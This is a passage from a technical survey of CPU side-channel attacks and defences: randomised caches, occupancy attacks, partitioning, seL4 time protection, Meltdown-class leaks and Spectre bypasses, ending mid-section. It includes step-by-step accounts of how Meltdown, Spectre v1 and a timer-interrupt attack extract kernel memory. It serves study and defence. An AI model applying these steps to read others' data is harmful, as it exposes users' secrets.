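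Song and colleagues simulated the attack in favourable conditions, assuming that nothing else was running and that the attacker could make the victim perform a single memory access on demand. A busy computer would slow the attack down. But the designers had also based their estimates on ideal conditions, so the results show that the designers' safety margins were wrong.

Song and colleagues thought randomisation could be repaired. They proposed changing the key after a set number of evictions instead of accesses, because ordinary programs cause far fewer evictions than attacks do. They estimated that if CEASER-S changed its key after 14 evictions per line, an attacker would need about 204 years to find a usable eviction set. The estimate covers only the search methods known at the time, and a faster method had already overturned CEASER's original estimate.

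### Mirage

*MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2020) describes a cache designed to have no eviction sets for an attacker to find. A cache stores each line of data with a tag that records the address it came from. Normally, each tag belongs to one fixed data slot, but Mirage connects tags to data with pointers. A new line's tag can go into either of two sets chosen by encryption, while its data replaces a line picked at random from the entire cache. Since the victim's access could have removed any line, of which a 16-megabyte cache holds about 262,000, the attacker learns nothing about the victim's address from which line disappeared.

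This works as long as there is always a free tag. Otherwise the hardware must remove a line from the same set, which leaks information just as an ordinary cache does. Mirage therefore gives each set 14 places for tags although it needs only 8 on average, and puts each new tag in the emptier of its two candidate sets. A set holding N tags can gain another only if the other candidate holds at least as many. If p(N) is the probability that a set holds N tags, then for large N

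p(N+1) ≈ 8/(N+1) × p(N)²

Each extra place roughly squares the already small chance of running out. At one new line per nanosecond, a cache with four spare places per set would run out every 0.16 seconds, with five every two years, and with six, Mirage's default, every 10¹⁷ years. If Mirage chose between the two sets at random, even six spare places would run out about every 2,600 new lines. Saileshwar and Qureshi checked the formula against a simulation of ten trillion insertions, which was long enough to test up to four spare places.

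Mirage's guarantee covers attacks that depend on competition for a set, and assumes that the encryption behaves randomly and the key stays secret. Mirage also keeps separate copies of shared read-only memory for programs that do not trust each other, which blocks Flush+Reload on shared libraries. It cannot keep separate copies of memory that several programs write to, so programs must not use such memory for secret computations. In simulation, Mirage needed 20% more storage than an ordinary cache and was 2% slower.

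### Attacks on total occupancy

Mirage hides which line the victim loaded, but not that it loaded one. An attacker can learn how much memory the victim is using by filling much of the cache and counting how many of its own lines are evicted. Saileshwar and Qureshi acknowledged that Mirage does not prevent this, which is called a cache occupancy attack.

An attacker learns less from cache occupancy than from a precise eviction set, but changes in memory use over time can be distinctive. *EXAM* (2025) used occupancy on Apple's M-series chips to identify the websites a user was visiting, even when the attacker's code ran in a different browser. It also showed that an attacker could steal pixels from another website and capture the screen. Apple's chips do not use these randomised designs, but occupancy attacks do not need the information those designs hide, namely which addresses compete with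 each other.

Researchers disagree about whether occupancy can also reveal a cryptographic key. *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (2023) reported recovering AES keys from a simulated Mirage. The victim used the table-based version of AES, and the attacker timed reads of its own data after each encryption. In *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*, Cao and Saileshwar (2025) found that the simulation had reset Mirage's random number generator to the same seed, 42, before every encryption. This made the random evictions identical each time, so small differences between encryptions were detectable. With a new seed for each encryption, the attacker's timings varied by around 100,000 cycles, compared with a few thousand before, and the attack failed.

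Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025), who ran the original study, replied in *Addendum*. They ran the corrected simulation with two different keys and the same message, and found a statistically significant difference in the attacker's timings (p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹²). This is evidence that some information about the key leaks, but it does not show how many encryptions an attacker would need to recover a key. They left a full attack on the corrected version for later work. Both sides agree that occupancy leaks some information in any cache where programs compete for space.

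Chakraborty and colleagues recommend separating programs from each other, which SassCache partly does. It randomises addresses and also limits each security domain (a program or group of programs that trust each other) to part of the cache.

### Dividing the cache

Full partitioning prevents occupancy attacks, because a program cannot evict anything from space it is not allowed to use. Saileshwar and Qureshi describe fixed partitions as the only known effective defence against these attacks.

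Way partitioning reserves some of the ways in every set for each domain. In a 16-way cache, one domain might get four ways and another twelve. Some Intel server processors have a feature of this kind, Cache Allocation Technology, intended mainly to stop one program from slowing down another. It restricts where a program can load new lines, but the program can still hit lines in another domain's ways, so Flush+Reload still works on shared memory.

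DAWG (Dynamically Allocated Way Guard), which researchers at MIT proposed in 2018, closes this gap. A program can hit only on lines in its own ways, and each domain has its own copy of any shared read-only data. DAWG also divides the records the cache uses to choose which line to evict, because one program's reads could otherwise influence another's evictions. A cache with 16 ways can separate at most 16 domains, and each gets a smaller cache.

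Page colouring partitions a cache without new hardware. A 4,096-byte page covers 64 consecutive lines, which map to 64 consecutive sets. A cache with 2,048 sets therefore has 32 groups of sets, called colours, and a page's physical address determines its colour. If the operating system gives one program only pages of the first 16 colours and another only pages of the other 16, their data never share a set in that cache. But colouring also divides main memory, so a program with a quarter of the colours can use only a quarter of the memory.

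### Time protection in seL4

Colouring cannot divide the innermost cache, because its 64 sets make only one colour, so the operating system has to flush that cache whenever it switches between programs. Time protection combines colouring and flushing. *Time Protection* (2018) describes a version for the seL4 kernel that colours the caches that cores share and flushes the components it cannot divide.

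All programs use the kernel's code, so the presence of a line of that code in the cache can show what another program has asked the kernel to do. Time protection therefore gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, stored in that domain's colours.

Flushing creates another channel because the processor must write modified lines back to memory. A flush takes longer if the previous program wrote more data, and the next program could notice the delay. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) describes the remedy, which is to start the next domain no earlier than a fixed padding time after the previous domain's time slice ends. The system's designer sets the padding, which must cover the slowest possible flush and any delay in the kernel's response to the timer.

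*Time Protection* reports that this closed all the timing channels it studied, with a small to negligible loss of performance. It also found that Intel-type processors lacked the selective flush operations needed for complete protection. Flushing does not protect against a program running on the same core at the same time, as in the attack on language models, so the kernel must also prevent two domains from sharing a core's threads.

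A proof that time protection works would give stronger assurance than testing. seL4's developers had already proved that no information passes between isolated programs through storage, such as memory that the kernel manages. No equivalent proof existed for timing when *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) described how to construct one. Its method treats the hidden state of the hardware, such as the contents of caches and predictors, as another kind of storage. Proving that one domain cannot affect another's timing then means proving that the first cannot leave information in that state.

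The argument holds only if manufacturers guarantee, as Ge and colleagues want, that software can divide or reset every shared component. Without that guarantee, a kernel proof does not cover components that its writers did not know existed.

### What it costs, and what has shipped

Most estimates of the overhead of randomised caches came from simulators until Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026) built four of them for *Randomized Caches in Hardware*. They added each design to the same open-source processor, ran the processor on a reprogrammable chip and timed complete programs, some of which executed more than a trillion instructions. Simulations typically cover a few billion at most.

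Encrypting an address takes a few cycles, and this delay caused most of the drop in work done per cycle for every design except SassCache, which also had more cache misses. The added circuitry also forced the whole processor to run at a lower clock speed. The first version of Mirage reached only 65% of the normal clock speed. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by redesigning the slowest circuits in three of the caches, while ScatterCache needed no redesign.

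| Design | Slowdown, general programs | Slowdown, graph processing | Extra area (whole system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| SassCache, redesigned | 6.8% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| CEASER-S, redesigned | 9.0% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Mirage, redesigned | 13.4% | 15.5% | 14.1% |

The slowdowns reflect both the lower clock speed and the reduced work per cycle. They come from a small processor running at about 200 megahertz, so they may not carry over to a commercial chip with a different layout. Even so, Mirage's slowdown is several times the 2% that its designers estimated, partly because their simulation assumed an unchanged clock speed.

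Of these defences, way partitioning is the most established in commercial products, though manufacturers sell it mainly for managing performance. Any operating system that controls physical memory can use page colouring, but Weiss and colleagues note that consumer systems generally leave it off because of its overhead and limited support. Time protection for seL4 is a prototype, DAWG remains a research design, and Wang and colleagues describe the practical deployment of randomised caches as largely unexplored.

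In 2020, Song and colleagues knew of no commercial processor whose last-level cache used several mappings, and complexity is one reason. They pointed out that a cache handles many requests at once and must check whether they conflict. An ordinary cache compares a new request's set with the set of each request in progress. If each address has K possible sets and T requests are in progress, the cache may need up to K²T comparisons, which is 2,560 instead of ten for 16 mappings and ten requests. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in CEASER-S, where the circuits that compared new requests with lines being moved lowered the clock speed by 18%.

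Demand is also uncertain. Several mappings can reduce accidental conflicts between programs, but modern caches already have enough ways that the benefit is small. Manufacturers would therefore have to sell the feature on security alone, which Song and colleagues thought "might be a hard sale". Customers who accepted the slowdown would still need other defences against attacks on the innermost cache and, with most of these designs, against occupancy attacks.

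## Meltdown and its successors: fixes in silicon, in microcode and not at all

Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits processors that let a program briefly use data from the kernel's memory before they enforce the rule against reading it. The program leaves a trace of that data in the cache, then times the cache to recover it. Redesigned caches that stop one program from observing another's cache use don't prevent this attack, because the same program leaves the trace and times it.

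Operating-system makers had a fix ready around the time Meltdown was announced, and later processors do not have the flaw. But researchers have since found the same kind of leak in other internal storage of Intel and AMD processors, most recently in 2026. Each leak needed its own fix, and vendors have chosen not to fix some.

### How a forbidden read leaves a trace

A processor core can start an instruction before earlier ones have finished. During a slow read from main memory, for example, it carries out later instructions whose inputs are ready, which is called out-of-order execution. The core still makes the results final in the program's original order. If an instruction is illegal, the core discards the work it did on the instructions that follow it in the program. This discarded work is one form of transient execution.

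In principle, a process has no address for memory that belongs to anyone else. In 2018, however, the major operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every process's page table to avoid switching tables whenever a program called the kernel. The kernel's part of the table usually covered all of the computer's physical memory, including other programs' data, and only a permission bit stopped ordinary programs from reading that memory.

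Meltdown gets past it in four steps:

1. The attacker's program reads a byte at a kernel address. The processor fetches the byte and checks the permission bit at the same time, and a vulnerable processor passes the byte to the next instructions before it acts on the result of the check.
2. One of these instructions uses the byte to choose a page in an array of 256 pages that belongs to the attacker, and reads from that page. If the byte is 84, it reads page 84. None of the array was in the cache beforehand.
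3. The processor acts on the failed check. It raises an exception and erases the byte and everything computed from it, but the line from page 84 stays in the cache.
4. The program recovers from the exception and times a read from each of the 256 pages. Only page 84 is fast, so the byte was 84.

The second and third steps race each other. If the exception comes first, the attacker sees a zero and tries again.

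Timing 256 pages for every byte took up almost all of the attack's running time. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, therefore recovered one bit at a time, which needs only one timed read per bit. On an Intel Core i7-6700K, they read 12 megabytes of known kernel data at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with errors in 0.02% of it. At that speed, copying eight gigabytes of memory would take about four and a half hours. The fastest version used an Intel feature that suppresses the exception, and without it the speed was 123 kilobytes per second.

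Lipp and colleagues also recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. In a test at a hosting company, they controlled two customer accounts and used one to read data from the other's container, a package of software that shares its host's kernel with other packages. The attack works without an operating system bug or the victim's cooperation. Constant-time code does not help either, because the attacker reads the key directly instead of inferring it from the victim's behaviour.

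### Why only some processors had the flaw

A processor can run instructions out of order without exposing forbidden data. Lipp and colleagues tried the attack on several AMD and Arm processors. These also executed instructions past illegal reads and left traces in the cache, but the attack recovered no kernel data. Lipp and colleagues were unsure why, and thought a faster version of their program might succeed. The attack failed on AMD's processors because of their design. Randal (2023) reports in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that they were never vulnerable to the first variants of Meltdown.

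MITRE traces Meltdown to an access check that runs in parallel with the access, so later instructions can use the data before the check is complete. One remedy is to finish the check before fetching anything, but Lipp and colleagues expected this to slow down every memory read. They suggested reserving the upper half of the address range for the kernel, so that the processor could recognise a forbidden read from the address alone. Intel eventually found a simpler solution. As Randal describes it, a read that fails its check returns zero, so later instructions have nothing to leak.

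Randal points out that an out-of-order processor could have the Meltdown flaw even without branch prediction. Spectre uses wrong predictions to make the victim's own code mishandle data it is allowed to read. No permission check fails, so a processor that returns zero on failed checks is still vulnerable.

Fixing the check on kernel memory did not fix every check. Processors raise exceptions for many reasons, and in each case they must withhold data from the instructions that follow. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) examined these exceptions and found two more that leaked. One of them, raised when an array index is out of bounds, leaked on both Intel and AMD processors.

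### Removing the kernel from the page table

The first fix for Meltdown was in software. Some months before the disclosure, researchers had proposed a kernel change called KAISER to stop programs from finding out where the kernel was in memory. KAISER gives the kernel its own page table and removes nearly all kernel memory from the table used while an ordinary program runs. Lipp and colleagues noticed that this also blocks Meltdown, because the program's page table no longer maps the kernel memory that the attack tries to read. Linux adopted the change as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), and Windows and macOS introduced similar changes. A few kilobytes of kernel memory must stay in the program's table because of how x86 processors enter the kernel. This memory contains no passwords or keys, but it may contain addresses that reveal the kernel's location.

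Page table isolation slows the system because the processor must change page tables on every entry to the kernel and again on every exit. On Intel processors of the time, each change took about 200 cycles, compared with 40 to 50 for the instruction that enters the kernel. Changing tables can also empty the processor's store of recent address translations, which it must then look up again. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*, processors with a feature called PCID avoid much of this by letting the kernel change tables without discarding all the translations.

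The slowdown therefore depends on how often a program calls the kernel and how much memory it uses. Gregg (2018) measured it for Netflix, his employer, in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*. In a test program that did little but call the kernel, the loss ranged from 1% to more than 800%. In the worst case the processor spent half its cycles looking up address translations. A database test that made 75,000 calls per second on each processor lost 5%, and a stress test with 210,000 calls lost 25%, at least twice what Gregg's model had predicted. Gregg expected Netflix's own systems to lose between 0.1% and 6%, and less than 2% after tuning.

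KPTI slowed individual Linux kernel operations by an average of 22% in tests, according to *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019). Receiving network data was 63% slower and reading a file was 59% slower. But *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga*, by the monitoring company Datadog, reports that kernel time on its customers' average host rose by less than 1% of total processor time. It returned to normal nine days later, presumably because corrected patches had arrived.

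Newer processors have removed most of this slowdown. Those that do not pass on forbidden data do not need KPTI. On tests that stress the Linux kernel, the full set of default defences against transient execution slowed older Intel processors by more than 30% and models from about 2021 by less than 3%. The original Meltdown flaw is fully fixed in this newer hardware, but Randal knew of only one major vendor, Arm, that had formally proved some of its processors free of Meltdown.

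### The same leak in other buffers

A core keeps data in many places besides its caches. Buffers hold values on their way to and from memory, registers hold the numbers a program is working on, and a divider may retain part of its last result. Programs that take turns on a core, or run on it at the same time, share these circuits. If the processor passes leftover data to the wrong instruction, even one whose work it will discard, that data may leak as the forbidden byte did in Meltdown.

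| Leak | Where the data was | Vulnerable processors | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, 2018 | Kernel memory | Intel since at least 2010, some Arm and IBM | Separate page tables, later silicon |
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Innermost data cache | Intel | Changed page-table entries; cache flush before a virtual machine runs |
| Data sampling, 2019 | Store buffer, fill buffers and others | Intel | Microcode that clears the buffers |
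| Zenbleed, 2023 | Vector registers | AMD Zen 2 | Microcode or a processor setting |
| Downfall, 2023 | Internal vector buffers | Intel, from the 2015 Skylake generation to about 2021 | Microcode |
| Transient scheduler attacks, 2025 | Innermost data cache, store queue | AMD Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Microcode plus operating-system changes |
| Floating-point divider leak, 2026 | Divider circuit | AMD Zen and Zen+ | A processor setting |

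Foreshadow exploited the page-table bit that marks whether an address is currently backed by memory. A read from an address without backing should fail, but Intel's processors ignored the bit during speculative execution and used the rest of the entry to look for data in the L1 data cache. This let code outside an SGX enclave read the enclave's data. For ordinary programs, the fix had almost no effect on performance, because the kernel only had to ensure that entries marked as unbacked never pointed to real memory. A guest operating system controls its own page tables, however, so hypervisors had to flush the L1 data cache before running a virtual machine. Oleksenko and colleagues found that the flush instruction Intel recommends stopped the leak, but an older instruction that also empties the caches did not.

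In 2019, several research groups published data sampling attacks, which leak data from processor buffers. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an ordinary program could reconstruct what the kernel had recently written by reading the store buffer, which holds written values that have not yet reached the cache. Related attacks read the fill buffers, which hold data in transit to and from the caches. These leaks are harder to exploit than Meltdown because the attacker cannot choose an address and has to sift through whatever data passes through the buffers.

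Intel's microcode update made VERW, an old, little-used instruction, also clear the buffers. The kernel runs it each time it returns to a program, which adds roughly 500 cycles. On cores that run two threads at once, one thread can still sample a buffer while the other is using it, and MITRE notes that clearing buffers between programs may not help there. Full protection required turning off the second thread, but Linux left it on by default because disabling it reduces speed.

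KPTI does not prevent data sampling. Oleksenko and colleagues found that marking the kernel's pages as invalid did not stop Meltdown. Removing the pages from the attacker's page table entirely did stop it, but forbidden reads still picked up data from the buffers. That leak disappeared only when they also cleared the buffers with VERW.

Zenbleed and Downfall both involved vector registers, which hold several numbers for one instruction to process together. Programs also use them to copy and compare text, so passwords pass through them. AMD's Zen 2 processors have a shortcut that uses a single bit to mark a register's upper half as zero. According to LRQA's *Zenbleed AMD side channel attack targets vectorised functions*, the processor mishandled this shortcut if it had to undo work at a particular moment after a wrong branch prediction. A program could then read another program's leftover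 data directly from its own register, without timing anything. Downfall used an Intel instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory. While running ahead, this instruction could pass on stale contents of an internal buffer. Intel's microcode blocks this, but Intel warned that the fix could slow programs that rely heavily on the instruction by as much as 50%.

The transient scheduler attacks of 2025 affect processors that AMD released after Meltdown became public. Oleksenko and colleagues found them by running random programs on a Zen 4 processor. In one attack, a virtual machine reads an address under which the cache happens to hold another virtual machine's data. The attacker never receives this data, but it affects how long the attacker's next instructions take, which reveals one bit. By repeating the measurement for other bits, the attacker can read any data the victim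 has recently used. The other attack lets an ordinary program learn bits from roughly the last 32 values written on the core, including the kernel's.

AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) traces both attacks to a "false completion". The processor predicts that a read will finish quickly and starts the instructions that need its result. If the read has not finished in time, those instructions briefly use the wrong data, and the processor later repeats them with the right data. AMD's design already prevented the wrong data from influencing what the processor loads into its cache, so Meltdown's method would have failed. But the wrong data could still change the timing of other instructions.

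A research tool called TREVEX found the latest of these leaks, in AMD's floating-point divider. The circuit can keep partial results from earlier divisions, and another program can recover them. *TREVEX* (2026) reports that even a malicious website could use the leak to obtain data from the operating system. The developers of Xen, a widely used hypervisor, warned in *Xen Security Advisory 488 v1* that one virtual machine might learn another's data. AMD (2026) scored the flaw 2.0 out of 10, arguing that kernels seldom do floating-point arithmetic and that the leaked data is limited in kind. These assessments are compatible because an attacker needs little access to exploit the divider, but few secrets pass through it.

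### How a repair reaches a machine

A processor loses its microcode updates when it is switched off, so the computer's firmware or operating system must load them again at every start. A fix from Intel or AMD therefore goes first to the makers of motherboards and operating systems, and then to whoever maintains each machine. A customer who rents a virtual machine depends on the cloud provider to install the fix.

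Microcode alone is often not enough. For the transient scheduler attacks, AMD lists minimum microcode versions for sixteen processor types, but the new microcode only enables the VERW instruction to clear the relevant structures. The operating system or hypervisor must still run VERW each time it hands control to less trusted code, and before the core goes idle. If the kernel is updated but the microcode is old, the kernel runs VERW but nothing gets cleared. AMD's processors do not set the flag that would indicate the new ability, so the kernel has to compare microcode version numbers. Inside a virtual machine, it has to rely on the hypervisor to report the ability correctly.

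The fix for the divider leak is different because the operating system only has to change one bit in a control register. An AMD engineer's *x86/CPU* patch went into the main version of Linux, then into the older versions that Linux's maintainers support, and then into Google's operating system for servers. Machines running any other version remain exposed until someone copies the change into that version by hand.

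Repairs can also be wrong. An earlier leak came through the circuit that divides whole numbers, and Linux developers tried to stop it by dividing 1 by 1 to overwrite the data left there. Their first patch did this in the code that handles division errors. Reviewers rejected it shortly before it would have entered the main kernel, and the developers moved the division to the point where the kernel returns to a program. Oleksenko and colleagues tested both versions and found that only the second stopped the leak.

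### Processors and leaks without a repair

Besides the two transient scheduler attacks, Oleksenko and colleagues reported that programs on several AMD processors could read two registers that should have been inaccessible to them. One usually contains the processor core's number, and the other contains configuration settings. AMD had earlier stated in a white paper that its processors did not have this type of leak. It accepted the findings but does not plan a fix because it considers the data harmless. Intel had made the same decision about a similar leak.

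Other processors go without a fix because of their age. In April 2018, Intel stopped work on microcode against one variant of Spectre for several processor families introduced between about 2007 and 2010. Its reasons included the difficulty of adding the protection to those designs and its belief that most of the remaining machines were closed systems, on which attackers could not easily run code. MITRE also cautions that vendors may not be able to patch every processor or every weakness.

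Old processors stay in use for a long time. The chips with the divider leak include AMD's EPYC 7001 server series, which went on sale in 2017, and a related series for embedded equipment. AMD published its bulletin about them in April 2026. A server's owner can install a new kernel, but the owner of a phone or an industrial controller usually has to wait for the manufacturer to supply one, and manufacturers stop supplying them long before every device is out of service. If a leak is discovered after that, the only complete remedy is to replace the hardware.

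Some operators turn off available fixes. Linux has start-up options for disabling individual defences, which Gregg used to compare speeds with and without KPTI. These defences give little protection to a company that runs only its own software on its own servers, since an attacker who can run code there has usually broken in already. AMD leaves the decision to administrators and advises them to weigh the risk to their workloads against the possible loss of performance. The case for turning defences off is weaker for a desktop computer, whose browser runs code from strangers all day, and it does not apply to a cloud server whose customers do not trust each other.

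Operators who accept the risk can point to the lack of known attacks. In July 2025, heise online's *New security vulnerabilities in various modern AMD Ryzen and Epyc processors* reported that the transient scheduler attacks had apparently not been exploited, since Microsoft had found them through preventive research. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54505* (2026), a database entry on the divider leak, listed its exploitation as "none" ten days after AMD's bulletin. Both reports appeared soon after disclosure, before attackers had much time to act. Such an attack would also be hard to notice. The fastest version of Meltdown uses only ordinary memory reads and never calls the kernel, so it leaves nothing in the records that administrators normally check after a break-in.

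## Spectre: eight years of defending branch prediction

Researchers disclosed Spectre in January 2018, together with Meltdown. Meltdown lets an attacker read forbidden memory directly, whereas Spectre makes another program read its own memory and leave a trace of it in the cache. Intel removed the cause of Meltdown, but vendors could not do the same for Spectre because it exploits branch prediction, which processors need for speed. They have instead tried to keep attackers from influencing predictions, or to make wrong predictions harmless. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past these defences, most recently in 2026.

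### A bounds check predicted wrongly

A branch is a point where a program can continue in more than one place. The choice may depend on a value that takes hundreds of cycles to arrive from main memory, so the processor predicts the outcome from what the program did before and starts executing the predicted path. Work done after a wrong prediction leaves traces in the cache, as in Meltdown.

Variant 1 of Spectre (v1) exploits conditional branches, such as the bounds check in this code:

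```
if (x < length)
    y = table[array[x] * 4096];
```

The check stops the program from reading past the end of the array. Suppose that the code belongs to the kernel and that an ordinary program can choose x. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker calls the code many times with valid values of x, and the predictor learns that the check succeeds.
2. The attacker pushes `length` out of the cache and passes a value of x that is too large. If the array starts at address 10,000 and a secret byte is at address 74,000, the attacker passes 64,000.
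3. While the processor waits for `length`, it follows the prediction, reads the secret byte and uses it to choose one of 256 pages in the table.
4. The processor discovers its mistake, and the attacker finds the page by cache timing, as in Meltdown.

Permission checks do not stop this read, because the kernel is allowed to read the secret. Only the bounds check would block it, and the processor has not finished evaluating that check. The original paper, *Spectre Attacks* (2018), concluded that speculative execution undermines many software protections, including process separation and the usual defenses against cache attacks.

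Programmers can add an instruction after a bounds check that stops the processor from running ahead, or compute the index with arithmetic that makes an out-of-range value harmless even after a wrong prediction. Both defenses require finding the dangerous branches first. Compilers and kernels look mainly for bounds checks, but *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) points out that any conditional branch can send the processor down the wrong path. For example, a program may check whether an object contains a pointer or a number. If the processor wrongly predicts a pointer, it may treat a number chosen by the attacker as an address and read from it.

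Vendors still rely on software to defend against Spectre v1. In April 2026, AMD responded to a report of a new way to extract data from transient execution on all its Zen processors. It classified the method as a technique for exploiting known flaws such as Spectre v1 and referred programmers to its existing guidance (AMD, 2026).

### Training the predictor to misdirect another program

Variant 2 (v2) exploits indirect branches, which jump to an address held in a register or memory. The kernel uses one, for example, to call a function that a device driver has registered. The processor predicts the destination from its branch target buffer, a table of where earlier branches went. In the processors of 2018, a branch in one program could share an entry in this table with a branch in another program or in the kernel.

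The attacker therefore runs a branch that shares a predictor entry with a kernel branch, and makes it jump repeatedly to a chosen address. When the kernel reaches its own branch, the processor predicts the same address and speculatively executes the kernel code there. The attacker picks an address where existing instructions, called a disclosure gadget, read memory and leave a trace in the cache. Variant 2 lets the attacker use a gadget anywhere in the kernel, whereas variant 1 requires one right after a mispredicted check.

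The first widespread defence was the retpoline, which replaces each indirect jump with a call and a return. Processors predict returns from a separate table, the return stack buffer, to which every call adds the address where the program should resume. In a retpoline, that address leads to a loop that does nothing. The program then overwrites the real return address, which is on the stack, with the jump's intended destination. The processor speculatively runs the loop until it reads the real address, then goes there without using the predictor entry that the attacker trained.

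*TONTOU*, a 2026 MIT paper by Trujillo and Yan, describes what happened next. In 2022, the Retbleed attack showed that returns were not safe either. On Intel processors, a long run of returns could empty the return stack buffer, after which the processor used predictions that an attacker could train. On AMD processors, the attacker could create a branch target entry that matched the return itself. The Intel fix keeps count of calls and refills the buffer when it runs out. The AMD fix sends every kernel return through a single return instruction and cleans the predictor's entry for that instruction each time a program enters the kernel.

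Inception, published in 2023, defeated the AMD fix. An AMD processor can predict a call at an instruction that isn't a branch at all. By the time it detects the error, it has added an address to the return stack buffer. An attacker could use this to corrupt the buffer while the kernel was running, after the cleaning at entry. AMD responded with a routine called saferet, which makes a harmless call immediately before every return so that the newest entry in the buffer is safe.

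### Isolating the predictor in hardware

Newer processors also have a hardware feature, indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS), that prevents kernel branches from using destinations learned from ordinary programs. The kernel originally had to activate IBRS at each entry, but later Intel and AMD processors apply it automatically.

The processor predicts a branch's destination using a record of recently executed branches, which Intel's hardware did not isolate between programs and the kernel. In 2022, branch history injection exploited this. A program ran a chosen sequence of branches just before calling the kernel, which made a kernel branch use a destination learned from a different kernel branch. The attacker could reach only places that the kernel already jumps to, so useful gadgets were harder to find. Researchers therefore thought the attack impractical without eBPF, a facility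 for loading small programs into the kernel, and Linux turned eBPF off for ordinary users. In 2024, the InSpectre Gadget project showed that the attack also worked with code already in the kernel. Intel then recommended clearing the history at every kernel entry on older processors and isolating it in hardware on newer ones.

Three attacks in 2025 got past hardware isolation in different ways. *Training Solo*, by the Amsterdam security group VUSec, showed that an attacker can make the kernel train its own branches. The training happens entirely inside the kernel, so isolating the kernel from the program does not help. Some of these attacks used cBPF, a simpler relative of eBPF that Linux still lets ordinary programs load, for instance to restrict their own access to the kernel. One of VUSec's exploits read the file of password hashes. Intel responded with a new instruction that acts as a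 branch history barrier, and advised that kernels clear the history after running cBPF programs that attackers could use in this way.

Branch Privilege Injection, by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploited a delay in Intel's branch predictor. The processor labels each prediction with the privilege of the code that produced it, but it updates the predictor slightly after the branch runs. If a program entered the kernel at the right moment, its prediction could be labeled as the kernel's and used by the kernel. Intel issued new microcode in response.

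VMSCAPE, also from ETH Zurich, attacked virtual machines. Processors already stopped a guest from controlling predictions in the host's kernel but did not fully separate the guest from the host's ordinary programs. One of those programs emulates the virtual machine's devices and may hold its secrets. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the attack leaked 32 bytes per second on AMD's Zen 4. The Linux fix, tracked in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40300 kernel* (2025), flushes the predictor after a guest runs and before such a program resumes.

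*SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, attributes such failures to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, unclear attacker models and optimistic assumptions. Branch Privilege Injection fits the first of these, since Intel's isolation was sound in principle but the hardware applied it too late. Training Solo is harder to repair because the attack succeeds even when isolation works as designed.

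### Interrupts between cleaning and use

Trujillo and Yan noticed that most v2 defences clean or isolate the predictor and then rely on nothing disturbing it until the next protected branch. If the kernel cleans the predictor at entry, it may run a lot of code before reaching that branch, while with saferet the gap is only two instructions. An attacker who can make other kernel code run in the gap may be able to corrupt the predictor again.

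Their method, interrupt injection, uses timers. Any Linux program can set a timer, and when it expires the processor interrupts whatever it is doing, even in the kernel, to run a piece of kernel code called an interrupt handler. The AMD attack works as follows:

1. The attacker plants false call predictions, as in Inception, so that the interrupt handler will corrupt the return stack buffer.
2. The attacker sets a timer and calls the kernel. A second thread on the same core keeps pushing saferet's instructions out of the cache, which slows them down and widens the gap.
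3. Saferet makes its harmless call, and the timer expires before the return. The interrupt handler runs and overwrites the safe entry with the address of a disclosure gadget.
4. The handler finishes, the kernel executes its return, and the processor runs ahead into the gadget.

Trujillo and Yan tested four processors with Linux's default defences on. They first measured how often they could make an interrupt arrive during a chosen system call, then how often an attack caused the intended misprediction.

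| Processor | Defence tested | Interrupts inside the call, best setting | Attempts causing a misprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Saferet | 97% | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Saferet | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Software loop that clears history | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Hardware isolation of history | 45% | 0.22% |

An attacker can try many thousands of times, so even the lowest non-zero rate yields mispredictions. Zen 4 resisted because Inception corrupts only part of its return stack buffer and leaves the newest entry intact. Trujillo and Yan think the attack could still work there if the interrupt handler contains a certain kind of instruction.

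The researchers built a complete attack for Zen 2. Linux places its code and data at random locations, and the attack found them in all ten trials, taking a median of just over nine minutes. It then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy. It searched for the password file by checking whether pages began with "root". The machine had 16 gigabytes of memory, or about four million pages, but the attacker's program filled more than 10 gigabytes with its own data and could skip those pages. The search took 18 minutes on average and found the file in five of ten attempts. It used all eight cores, and the program would probably be slower and more conspicuous on a busy server.

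The Intel results show less, because the mispredictions occurred in code that Trujillo and Yan had added to the kernel themselves, with a gap they had deliberately lengthened. A real attack would also need a suitable gadget at a place the kernel already jumps to, though earlier work has found some. The failure on Arrow Lake is puzzling because they saw no mispredictions with the same setting on Raptor Lake, an older Intel processor. They suspect that Intel implemented the setting differently in the two generations.

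AMD released a patch, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Intel confirmed the behaviour but considers a fix unnecessary because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". Arm, whose processors use similar defences, considers the attack a kind of leakage that it does not actively protect against.

The obvious fix is to clean the predictor again when the interrupt ends, which should work on AMD. On older Intel processors it could help the attack, which succeeds when the branch history is the same before the training branch and the victim branch. Clearing the history after every interrupt would guarantee that match. On newer processors, the barrier instruction that Intel introduced after Training Solo may solve the problem. Blocking interrupts during the gap would avoid the problem, but the kernel would have to block them at every return under saferet,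 or for most of its running time under the defences that clean at entry.

### Old predictions for new code

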